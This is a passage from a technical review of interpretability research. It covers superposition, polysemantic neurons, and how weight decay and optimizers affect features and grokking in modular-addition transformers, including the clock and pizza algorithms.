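The sum runs over all features, including $i$. The result is 1 for a feature with its own dimension, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair, and 2/5 for each corner of a pentagon.

When $m$ is at least $n$, every feature can have its own perpendicular direction and the loss can reach zero, so superposition should disappear if lack of room is its only cause. Even in a narrow layer, the data and the width do not fully determine how the features are arranged. Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent had trouble moving from one geometry to another, such as from a pentagon to two opposite pairs. For the models with two hidden dimensions, they had to train several copies and keep the one with the lowest loss.

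Extra room does not guarantee neurons with a single meaning either. Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. For example, two features with directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular, so they do not interfere, but both neurons respond to both features.

### Neurons that share features by accident

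Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, studied a variant of the toy model with at least as many neurons as features. Each training example contains exactly one feature, with value 1, and the model has no bias. They added an L1 penalty equal to $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations.

When only feature $i$ is present, the hidden activations are simply that feature's weights $w_{i1}, \dots, w_{im}$. Reconstruction makes each weight grow in proportion to its current size, while the penalty shrinks every weight at the same constant rate. Leaving out constant factors and the influence of other features,

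$$\frac{d|w_{ik}|}{dt} = (1-\|w_i\|^2)\,|w_{ik}| - \lambda$$

A weight therefore grows only if it is larger than $\lambda/(1-\|w_i\|^2)$. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and a squared length of 0.9, this threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.3 grows and a weight of 0.05 shrinks. As the squared length approaches 1, the threshold rises and the weights fall below it one by one, until a single neuron represents the feature. This is usually the neuron with the largest weight at random initialization.

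Two features start with their largest weights on the same neuron with probability $1/m$. If those weights have the same sign, each feature produces a false output for the other, and the resulting error pushes at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the false output is negative and the ReLU removes it, so nothing separates the two features. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

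$$\frac{n^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256, 16 in a layer of 1,024 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained models across this range, and the counts agreed fairly well with the formula. The expected number falls below one only with more than 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature. A follow-up paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), reports that noise in the neurons can also cause polysemanticity.

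This model's hidden layer has no activation function, so its axes would have no special status without the L1 penalty. The penalty creates a privileged basis, much as Adam can in the residual stream.

The result depends heavily on how often features occur together in the training data. If two features with weights of 1 and −1 on the same neuron appear together, they cancel and the network loses both. A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* predicted that accidental sharing would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that this was worth testing, but expected sharing to persist because most unrelated features rarely coincide. Few people train large networks with an L1 penalty on activations, so the experiment proves that accidental sharing is possible but doesn't measure how common it is.

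Comparing models trained from different random seeds could help distinguish accidental pairs of features from pairs caused by lack of room. Accidental pairs depend on the starting weights, so they should differ from seed to seed. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, so some pairs caused by lack of room should recur across seeds.

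### Superposition that disappears with longer training

Too little training can also look like superposition. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with 20 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions, enough for every feature to have its own. Bal used three random seeds and counted a feature as superposed if its share of a dimension was between 0.1 and 0.9.

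| Sparsity | Superposed after 1,500 steps | Superposed after 8,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | about 8% | 0% |
| 0.99 | about 82% | 0% |

After 8,000 steps, the loss was close to zero and every feature had its own dimension. Training probably took this many steps because rare features provide few gradients. At a sparsity of 0.99, a feature is present in 1% of examples, compared with 5% at 0.95, so it takes about five times as many steps to appear equally often.

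This is strictly an effect of undertraining rather than of the training recipe, because the short runs had not yet reached the loss of the long ones. But it could also mislead studies of larger models. Some names and facts appear only a few times in a language model's training data, and their representations may overlap with others because training ended too early to separate them. Bal's evidence for this effect comes only from the toy model.

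### Weight decay as a control on superposition

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses weight decay to control the amount of superposition in its version of the toy model, where some features are much more frequent than others. The model represents 1,000 features in 10 to 100 dimensions and is trained with a modified AdamW, with a weight-decay setting $\gamma$ that ranges from −1 to 1. Positive values apply ordinary weight decay. Negative values instead pull the length of every feature's vector toward 1, which keeps even rare features represented.

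With small or negative $\gamma$, the network represented nearly all the features. With large $\gamma$, it represented only about as many features as it had dimensions, mostly the frequent ones. Liu and colleagues then used 10,240 features to examine how the loss falls as the number of dimensions $m$ grows.

| | Strong superposition ($\gamma = -1$) | Weak superposition ($\gamma = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
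| Main source of error | overlap between features | features left out |
| Loss when frequencies follow a power law | roughly proportional to $1/m$ | follows a power law that depends on the frequencies |
| Loss when frequencies follow another pattern | roughly proportional to $1/m$ | does not follow a power law |

Under strong superposition, many more than $m$ directions share a space of $m$ dimensions, and the loss comes from their overlap. The squared overlap between two directions is typically about $1/m$, so doubling the width roughly halves the loss.

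Under weak superposition, the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the features the network leaves out. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ above 1, and the network represents exactly $m$ features, the loss falls as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$. With $\alpha = 1.5$, doubling the width, and therefore $m$, reduces the loss by only about 29%. The regularizer can thus change how the loss scales with width, as well as how many features the network represents.

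At the same width, networks with more superposition also had lower loss, so these runs do not compare networks at equal loss. The strongest superposition came from the rule for negative $\gamma$, which ordinary training does not use. The toy model's settings may not carry over to language models. Language models are commonly trained with a weight decay of 0.1, as in the 7-billion-parameter runs by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, yet Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in all four families of open language models they examined.

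Weight decay can also change which features overlap. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. These words are correlated, unlike the features in the simplest toy models, so overlap can be useful. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, the presence of one helps the network reconstruct the other.

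With 200 hidden dimensions, the words formed clusters by meaning, such as sports or proper names. The clusters became weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back. Prieto and colleagues explain this by the size of the weights. If each word needs a direction of length about 1 and the ReLU filters out the interference, the squared weights add up to about 10,000. A network that relies on correlations between words can project them all onto 800 shared dimensions. Its squared weights then add up to only 800, so weight decay favours this solution.

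The same reasoning fits the results of Liu and colleagues. Their features were independent, so a network could not use one to reconstruct another. It could reduce its weights only by shortening or dropping feature directions, and doing this to rare features increased the loss least. Weight decay may therefore make a network drop features when it is trained on one dataset and cluster them when it is trained on another. Prieto and colleagues suggest that their explanation also accounts for the clusters in real language models, which are usually trained with weight decay, but they did not retrain a language model without weight decay to check. Their evidence for the clusters in the word model includes two-dimensional projections, which can distort the distances between directions.

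Regularization can reduce the number of working neurons. Mehta (2019), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, observed that some filters in networks with batch normalization and ReLUs never activated. These dead filters appeared with weight decay or an L2 penalty, but not without regularization. A network with many dead filters has less capacity to represent features than its width would indicate.

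### Why MLP neurons do not need Adam

The axes of an MLP layer are special under any optimizer, unlike those of the residual stream, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately.

Suppose two neurons receive the values $(1, -1)$. A ReLU turns them into $(1, 0)$. If we rotate the values by 45 degrees before the ReLU, they become $(1.41, 0)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. The rotated layer computes a different function, and no rotation of the next layer's weights can correct the difference for all inputs.

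The special status only makes it possible for features to line up with neurons. How closely they line up could still depend on the training recipe, as the L1 experiment shows.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found practical evidence that the activation function matters. They looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". To test a candidate circuit, they replaced all activations outside it with their averages and checked whether the model still preferred the correct verb form.

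Circuits made of MLP activations, taken right after the activation function, were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. The layer adds these outputs to the residual stream, so they share its coordinates. With a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, which is as sparse as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. Some earlier evidence against neurons may therefore have come from measuring the wrong activations. The comparison between MLP activations and outputs also suggests that the outliers Adam produces on residual-stream axes do not make those axes a good basis for circuits.

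### Single neurons in large models

Whether a neuron has several meanings also depends on what one measures. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responds to both a question about password cracking and a seemingly unrelated one about the Gospels. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

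In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata treats these figures as rough because they depend on how one counts weak activations and defines a single job.

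The essay also revisits InceptionV1, an image network that was a source of famous examples of polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping the size and data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things.

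This is evidence against lack of room as the explanation for InceptionV1. As in Bal's result, better learning removed what had looked like superposition. But the improved networks may also have predicted better, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would be more interpretable at equal loss. Interpretability researchers disagree about how far the essay's conclusions extend. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, and estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals.

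A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. Keeping the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in those blocks and setting the rest to zero raised the loss by just 2.9%. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the increase in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number of neurons needed for each token rose about twentyfold, so a full account of one prediction involves more neurons in larger models.

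None of these comparisons isolates the optimizer or the regularizer. Arora, Tigges, Shone and their co-authors studied released models, and inneratom-ai compared released models of different sizes and families. Cammarata's comparison of InceptionV1 versions changed the architecture and the size. Cammarata also reports similar results for Kimi K3, which its developers trained with Muon, so mostly single-purpose neurons do not seem specific to AdamW. But Kimi K3 differs from the Qwen models in much more than its optimizer.

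The sparsity figures may be more sensitive to training choices. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that image networks trained with large learning rates had far fewer active, distinct neurons near the output. If language models behave similarly, the share of neurons they need for each token could vary with the learning rate, even for models of the same size trained on the same data.

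## Weight decay and delayed generalization in modular addition

Modular addition is the task where researchers have most closely tracked how a regularizer changes a circuit. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by a fixed number $P$, so with $P = 5$, adding 3 and 4 gives 2. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with no information about its size or order. It trains on some of the $P^2$ possible pairs of numbers and must predict the answers for the rest.

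In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of this kind. In their best-known run, a network learned division modulo 97 from half the table. It got almost all the training examples right within 1,000 steps but showed little sign of generalizing until step 100,000. Its accuracy on the other half became nearly perfect only after close to a million steps. They called this delayed generalization grokking.

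The delay grew quickly as the training data shrank. In a similar task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the networks had to train on at least about a quarter of the table. Near that limit, removing one more percentage point of the data lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. Of all the training changes that Power and colleagues tried, weight decay helped most, more than halving the data the network needed compared with most of the others.

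### How the trained network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that a one-layer transformer learned for modular addition. They trained it on 30% of the sums modulo 113, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1. Each step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch.

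The network places the numbers around a circle and adds by rotating. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ gets the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/P$. The computation has four steps:

1. The embeddings turn $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of their angles.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles of the two numbers, the cosine is $\cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$ and the sine is $\cos\alpha\sin\beta + \sin\alpha\cos\beta$.
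3. The output weights give each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.
4. The network adds up these scores over several frequencies.

For $3 + 4$ with $P = 5$ and $k = 1$, each unit is 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. Step 2 gives a cosine of $(-0.81)(0.31) - (-0.59)(-0.95) = -0.81$ and a sine of 0.59. These are the coordinates of the point at 144 degrees, which represents 2. The table shows the scores from step 3 and their sum.

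| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score at frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The correct answer scores 1 at every frequency, while wrong answers score high at some frequencies and low at others. Adding the scores across frequencies therefore widens the gap between the correct answer and the wrong ones, which matters more when $P$ is large. Nanda and colleagues' network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35.

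When the researchers kept only the parts of the output that the algorithm predicts, the loss fell by 70%. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably. Networks trained from four other random seeds used the same algorithm but with three or four frequencies, most of them different, so a statement about frequency 14 would apply to only one network.

### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

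Nanda and colleagues then used the algorithm to analyze how the network had changed during training, defining two measures. The restricted loss is the loss when only the final network's key frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task alone. The excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

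| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | – |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | high | falls |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly | falls sharply |

For 8,000 epochs, the network built its circuit while training and test loss stayed flat. Test accuracy jumped only during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorized solution that had been interfering with the circuit's answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes grokking as the controlled setting where measures of this hidden progress have been demonstrated most completely. However, researchers can calculate these measures only after training, once they know the final network's frequencies, so they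 can use them to explain the jump but not to predict when it will happen.

The fall in the squared weights suggests that decay drives the last two phases, and runs with other settings are a more direct test.

| Change from the main run | Result |
|---|---|
| No weight decay | Memorizes but does not generalize, and the excluded loss does not rise |
| Dropout instead of weight decay | Can generalize, but seems to take much longer |
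| $P = 53$, weight decay 1 | Never generalizes |
| $P = 53$, weight decay 5 | Groks |
| $P = 401$, weight decay from 0.3 to 8 | Generalizes at once, with no delay |
| At least 60% of the table as training data | Generalizes at once, with no delay |

The network did not seem to form the circuit without weight decay, so decay did more than clean up a circuit that would have formed anyway. Nanda and colleagues also tried decays of 0.3 and 3. They write that less decay made grokking slower, but the averages they list show the opposite, with about 3,000 epochs for a decay of 0.3 and 20,000 for 3. These figures are probably swapped, because later experiments agree with the written statement.

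The dropout networks also used sums of cosines, but their embeddings were spread over many frequencies, and the networks typically relied on five to nine. The researchers suggest that these networks had not trained long enough and that dropout requires redundancy. The circuit with only a few frequencies therefore partly reflects training with weight decay.

### Why weight decay favours the general solution

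In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute the change of solution to competition between a circuit that memorizes and one that generalizes, both of which can fit the training data. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large output scores with small weights.

Suppose the two circuits give the same outputs on the training data, but the memorizing circuit needs weights with a squared length of 100 and the general circuit needs 60. If the penalty is half the decay times the squared length, a decay of 0.01 gives the memorizing circuit a penalty of 0.5 and the general circuit a penalty of 0.3. The network can lower its total loss by shifting from the memorizing circuit to the general one, even though it already classifies every training example correctly. Doubling the decay doubles both penalties, so the general circuit still has the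 smaller one.

Generalization is delayed only if the general circuit is both more efficient than the memorizing circuit and slower to learn, so that the network memorizes first. In a simple simulation with two ready-made circuits, the delay disappeared when both were equally fast to learn. When the general circuit was less efficient, the test loss never fell.

The amount of data affects the two circuits differently. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights for every additional example, while a general circuit already gives the right answer. The general circuit should therefore win only above some critical dataset size, and this size should not depend on the strength of the decay. Varma and colleagues derived predictions from this argument and then tested them:

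- **Ungrokking.** They took networks that had learned the full table and continued training on a small part of it. Below a certain size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The curves for different decay strengths almost coincided.
- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, neither circuit should win clearly. Out of 200 runs slightly above that size, at least six ended with partial test accuracy after a delay.

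These results are strong evidence because the researchers predicted two effects that nobody had reported before. However, the theory simplifies the optimizer by adding the decay penalty to the loss. The experiments used AdamW, which does not minimize that sum exactly.

The results for $P = 53$ seem to conflict with Varma and colleagues' argument, which predicts that decay strength should affect the speed of the change but not its outcome. Nanda and colleagues suspected that memorizing such a small table takes so little weight that only strong decay favours the general circuit. Both groups could be right about what happened if the runs with a decay of 1 were too short.

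### Why learning rate times decay sets the clock

Weight decay shrinks every weight by the fraction $\eta\lambda$ (learning rate times decay) at each step. If the gradient no longer supports a weight, then after $s$ steps the remaining fraction is

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^s \approx e^{-\eta\lambda s}$$

With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.001 and a weight decay $\lambda$ of 1, decay shrinks a weight to 37% of its size in $1/(0.001 \times 1) = 1{,}000$ steps and to less than 1% in 5,000. A learning rate of 0.002 with a decay of 0.5 gives the same result, because the rate of shrinkage depends only on the product $\eta\lambda$. This makes $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps a natural unit for measuring training.

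Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, tested this with 1,890 transformers that learned addition modulo 23. They combined 42 learning rates with 45 decay values and trained each network for 60,000 steps with SGD. At moderate decay, the boundary between networks that only memorized and networks that grokked was close to

$$\eta = \frac{1.69 \times 10^{-5}}{\lambda}$$

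At this boundary, one unit of $1/(\eta\lambda)$ is about 59,000 steps, almost exactly the length of the runs. The networks below the boundary were therefore trained for less than one unit, and might have generalized with more time. Among the networks that grokked, the median time to reach 80% test accuracy was 0.92 units. All the runs used the same random seed and training examples, so the results do not show how much the boundary depends on either.

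Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, trained four-layer transformers with AdamW on half of the sums modulo 97, at a learning rate of 0.001. From 210 runs, Verma estimated that grokking starts at a weight decay of 0.0158 (95% interval 0.0109 to 0.0200). Nearly all networks grokked at a decay of 0.1. Raising the decay from 0.1 to 2 cut the time to grok from 1,090 epochs to 83. At a decay of 10, the networks collapsed and their attention heads had identical patterns.

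The threshold of 0.0158 also depends on the length of training, which Verma held fixed. At that weight decay, one unit is about 63,000 steps. For other architectures, Verma found thresholds of 0.0511 (plain MLP), 0.0365 (LSTM) and 0.0144 (Mamba).

Guerrero (2026), in *Directions That Don't Drift*, trained two-layer transformers on 40% of the sums modulo 97. With AdamW and a weight decay of 0.3, nearly twenty times Verma's threshold of 0.0158, the network did not grok within 20,000 steps. This was a single run with an unstable loss, but it is a reason not to assume that the threshold holds in other setups.

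The results are easier to compare in the same units. The conversion for Verma's runs assumes about ten steps per epoch, based on the batch size.

| Experiment | Training data, share of the table | One unit, in steps | Time to generalize, in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | 30% | 1,000 | about 10 |
| Guerrero, default Adam settings | 40% | 1,000 | 5.0 |
| Guerrero, lower $\beta_2$ and warm-up | 40% | 1,000 | 2.2 |
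| Verma, decay 0.1 | 50% | 10,000 | about 1.1 |
| Verma, decay 2 | 50% | 500 | about 1.7 |
| Pracher and colleagues | 70% | varied | 0.9 |

The product of learning rate and weight decay sets the length of a unit, but the number of units needed to generalize differs by a factor of ten across experiments. The experiments with more data needed fewer units, which fits the findings of Power and colleagues. But the experiments also differed in architecture, loss and the accuracy threshold for generalization, so the table does not isolate the effect of data.

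### How decay can build a circuit as well as prune it

Weight decay removes a memorized solution by shrinking the weights, but this does not explain how it helps the network build a new one. Pracher and colleagues propose that decay keeps the network from fitting its training data completely, and that the remaining error continues to train the features.

They derive this for squared loss and networks without biases or normalization. Let $\Lambda$ measure how easily the current features can change the output in a given direction, let $D$ be the number of layers, and let $\lambda'$ be the decay relative to the scale of the loss. If the features stay fixed, the share of the target that the network fails to fit in that direction is

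$$\frac{D\lambda'}{\Lambda + D\lambda'}$$

With $D\lambda' = 0.1$, a direction with $\Lambda = 9.9$ keeps an error of 1%, while one with $\Lambda = 0.1$ keeps 50%. The error is largest where the current features represent the task poorly. Training accuracy can be perfect despite this error, because the correct answer only needs the highest score. The gradient from the remaining error strengthens the missing features, which in modular addition are the circular ones.

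An experiment with 40 pairs of networks supports this account. In each pair, Pracher and colleagues pushed one network's features toward those of an already trained network, but only for the first 3,000 steps. The pushed networks reached 50% test accuracy after about 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. Changing the features early shortened the delay, even though the push ended long before the networks reached that accuracy.

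Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, describe decay as a survival threshold for neurons. In their two-layer network, each neuron has one set of weights for each of the two inputs and one for the output. Early in training, the strength of a frequency in one set grows in proportion to the product of its strengths in the other two. If all three have strength $x$ and are suitably aligned, then

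$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Cx^2 - \lambda x$$

for some constant $C$. The frequency grows only if $x$ starts above $\lambda/C$, so stronger decay leaves fewer surviving neurons. Wang and colleagues trained such networks with 10% of the training labels replaced by random ones:

| Weight decay | Correct training labels | Random training labels | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fitted | fitted | all wrong |
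| 0.0001 | fitted | fitted | almost all right |
| 0.0005 | fitted | forgotten | generalizes well |
| 0.001 | does not converge | does not converge | does not converge |

Both too little and too much weight decay prevented generalization, as in Verma's experiments. The decay values can't be compared with Verma's because the networks and training settings differ.

The timing of grokking does not by itself show that a circuit is forming. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which have no hidden layers where a circuit could form. Pracher and colleagues cite proofs that linear models with fixed features can generalize late, on the same timescale of $1/(\eta\lambda)$. Determining whether features are changing requires measuring them directly, as Nanda and colleagues did.

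### Grokking without weight decay

The best-known example of grokking, Power and colleagues' million-step run on modular division, used Adam without weight decay. They chose this setup to emphasize how late generalization can come. Wang and colleagues nevertheless cite the Power paper for the claim that weight decay was essential.

This run does not contradict the failed run without decay that Nanda and colleagues report. Power and colleagues trained 25 times as long, on a larger share of the table, and with small batches, whose noise also helped generalization in their tests. "No grokking without decay" may have meant only that 40,000 epochs were too few. Other forces can also move a network away from a memorized solution:

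- **Instabilities in Adam.** Thilak and colleagues argued in 2022 that grokking can come from sudden disruptions late in training, which they call slingshots. According to Nanda and colleagues, these may act as an implicit regularizer. They also complicated Nanda and colleagues' own runs with two-layer transformers.
- **A change from lazy to rich training.** Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, found grokking under plain gradient descent without regularization. By changing how little the features moved early in training, they could produce or remove the delay.
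- **Numerical precision.** In *Grokking at the edge of numerical stability* (2025), Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues argued that rounding errors often prevent grokking when there is no decay. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the correct answer's score leads the others by about 17, its computed probability can round to 1, and its gradient disappears. Networks could grok without decay when the researchers prevented this.
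- **Large starting weights.** Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute grokking to the size of the weights. They produced delayed generalization on images, language and molecules, and they could eliminate it on arithmetic tasks. Large starting weights let a network memorize quickly, after which regularization takes a long time to shrink them.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete because grokking also occurs without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent is already weakly biased toward efficient circuits and that weight decay adds to this bias. This would explain why grokking slows as weight decay decreases but still occurs at zero.

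### Muon and partial weight decay

The optimizer can also affect the delay. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, cite earlier work in which updates like Muon's shortened it, probably because Muon speeds up the learning of weak features, as it did in linear networks. If the general solution starts out weak, Muon would speed up its learning more than that of the memorized solution.

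Kumar and Sankaranarayanan studied whether a network can start to generalize while its training loss stays flat. They used weight decay and a simplified Muon update for the hidden layer of a small network. The Muon update takes steps of the same length however small the gradient is, so the weights can keep moving after the network has fitted the data.

In all 20 runs, test accuracy rose from zero to over 90% while the training loss varied by less than 8%. The share of the hidden activations' variation that depended only on the sum $a + b$ rose from about 2% to 12%. A new output layer, fitted to the hidden activations using only the training data, reached 90% test accuracy more than 3,000 steps before the network's own output did. The features were therefore useful well before the network used them effectively. These runs do not compare Muon with AdamW, so they do not measure how much faster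 Muon is.

Guerrero tested whether weight decay has to act on every part of the network. One group of transformers used ordinary AdamW with a weight decay of 1. In the other group, Guerrero kept the columns of the query and key matrices perpendicular to each other and at length 1, so decay could shrink only the other weight matrices.

| Setting | Ordinary AdamW | Query and key matrices exempt | p-value |
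|---|---|---|---|
| Default Adam settings | 5 of 5 grokked | 4 of 5 grokked | 0.18 |
| Lower $\beta_2$ and warm-up | 5 of 5 grokked | 2 of 5 grokked | 0.019 |

The p-values are for differences in average test accuracy late in training. Some exempt networks grokked, so grokking does not strictly require decay on the query and key matrices. This fits the finding that the circular features are mostly in the embeddings and the MLP. Guerrero concludes that the query and key matrices play no causal role in grokking, but the second row of the table makes that doubtful.

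The comparison also changes more than weight decay, because the exempt matrices had a different optimizer and could not grow or shrink. In a single run with ordinary AdamW and decay switched off for just these matrices, test accuracy passed 95% at epoch 2,500 but ended below 1%. Training accuracy repeatedly fell to chance in all the main variants, which Guerrero attributes to slingshots. Some of the differences could therefore come from Adam's instabilities rather than from weight decay.

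### What decay does and does not explain

The claim that weight decay drives circuit formation holds up well for small transformers trained with AdamW for tens of thousands of steps. In that setting, removing decay stopped the circuit from forming, and changing the decay strength largely predictably changed when it formed. The claim does not hold for every network that groks. A memorizing network needs some further push toward the general solution, and weight decay provides one that is steady and easy to control, but noise, dropout and the optimizer can also provide one.

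The delay therefore depends on the training recipe, as does the number of frequencies the circuit uses. Circular features seem less dependent on it, since they also appeared in networks trained with dropout and with Muon-like updates. However, other networks can solve the same task using algorithms other than the Fourier circuit.

### How far modular addition resembles language-model training

Size alone does not prevent grokking. In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 48-layer GPT-2-style transformer on arithmetic modulo 97. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, its embeddings changed from a disordered cloud into a ring, with most of their strength in a few frequencies. Although the network was large, it was trained on the same tiny dataset.

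Language-model pretraining differs from training on modular addition mainly in its data. A network learning modular addition trains on the same few thousand examples thousands of times and fits them perfectly long before it generalizes. A language model trains on most of its text only once, so it has no comparable period of perfect training accuracy. Pretraining is closer to the modular-addition runs with plenty of data, in which Nanda and colleagues found no delay in generalization.

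Modular addition and language modeling also differ in structure. Varma and colleagues attribute the sudden generalization in modular addition to the lack of intermediate circuits between a quickly learned, inefficient memorizing circuit and a slowly learned, efficient general one. Language requires many skills, such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and the circuits for them probably vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. Improvements in individual skills could then combine into a smooth curve.

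Weight decay also acts more slowly in language models. Its timescale, in training steps, is 1 divided by the product of the learning rate and the decay coefficient. The 7-billion-parameter runs by Sun, Canziani and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, which gives a timescale of about 33,000 steps, compared with 1,000 in Nanda and colleagues' network. The timescale lengthens as the learning rate falls toward the end of training. Decay can therefore keep reshaping a language model's weights throughout much of training, but a typical run may last only a few timescales.

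Delayed generalization is most plausible when a language model is trained many times on the same small set of examples, as in repeated fine-tuning on a narrow task. A researcher who finds only memorization at one checkpoint in such a run should look at later checkpoints before concluding that the model has no general circuit, even if the training loss has stopped falling.

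## Whether the same circuits form under other settings

Networks trained on modular addition usually represent the numbers as points on circles. Researchers have disagreed about whether all these networks use the circles in the same way, and about which training settings matter. There are fewer controlled comparisons for circuits in language models.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the Fourier algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described the "clock", because it treats the two numbers as points on a circle and adds their angles. They found that other networks average the two points instead, an algorithm they call the "pizza".

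Addition modulo 12 can be pictured on a clock face. The numbers 2 and 4 add up to 6, as do 1 and 5, and both pairs have their midpoint in the direction of 3. The numbers 7 and 11 also add up to 6 (18 minus 12), but their midpoint is in the opposite direction, toward 9. Every pair that adds up to 6 has its midpoint on the line from 3 to 9, and every other answer has its own line. A network can therefore find the answer from the line the midpoint is on. This fails for opposite numbers such as 6 and 12, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines meet.

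The two algorithms give different scores to a possible answer $c$:

$$\text{clock: } \cos w_k(a+b-c), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.87 for 2 and 4, 0.5 for 1 and 5, and 0 for 6 and 12. A pizza network makes up for pairs with a small factor by using several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle in such a network, it got 32.8% of the sums right.

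The clock algorithm has to multiply its two inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues therefore varied the mix of ordinary attention and attention fixed to be uniform. Networks with more ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm. Wider networks needed a larger share of it, and one very wide network learned the pizza algorithm even with fully ordinary attention.

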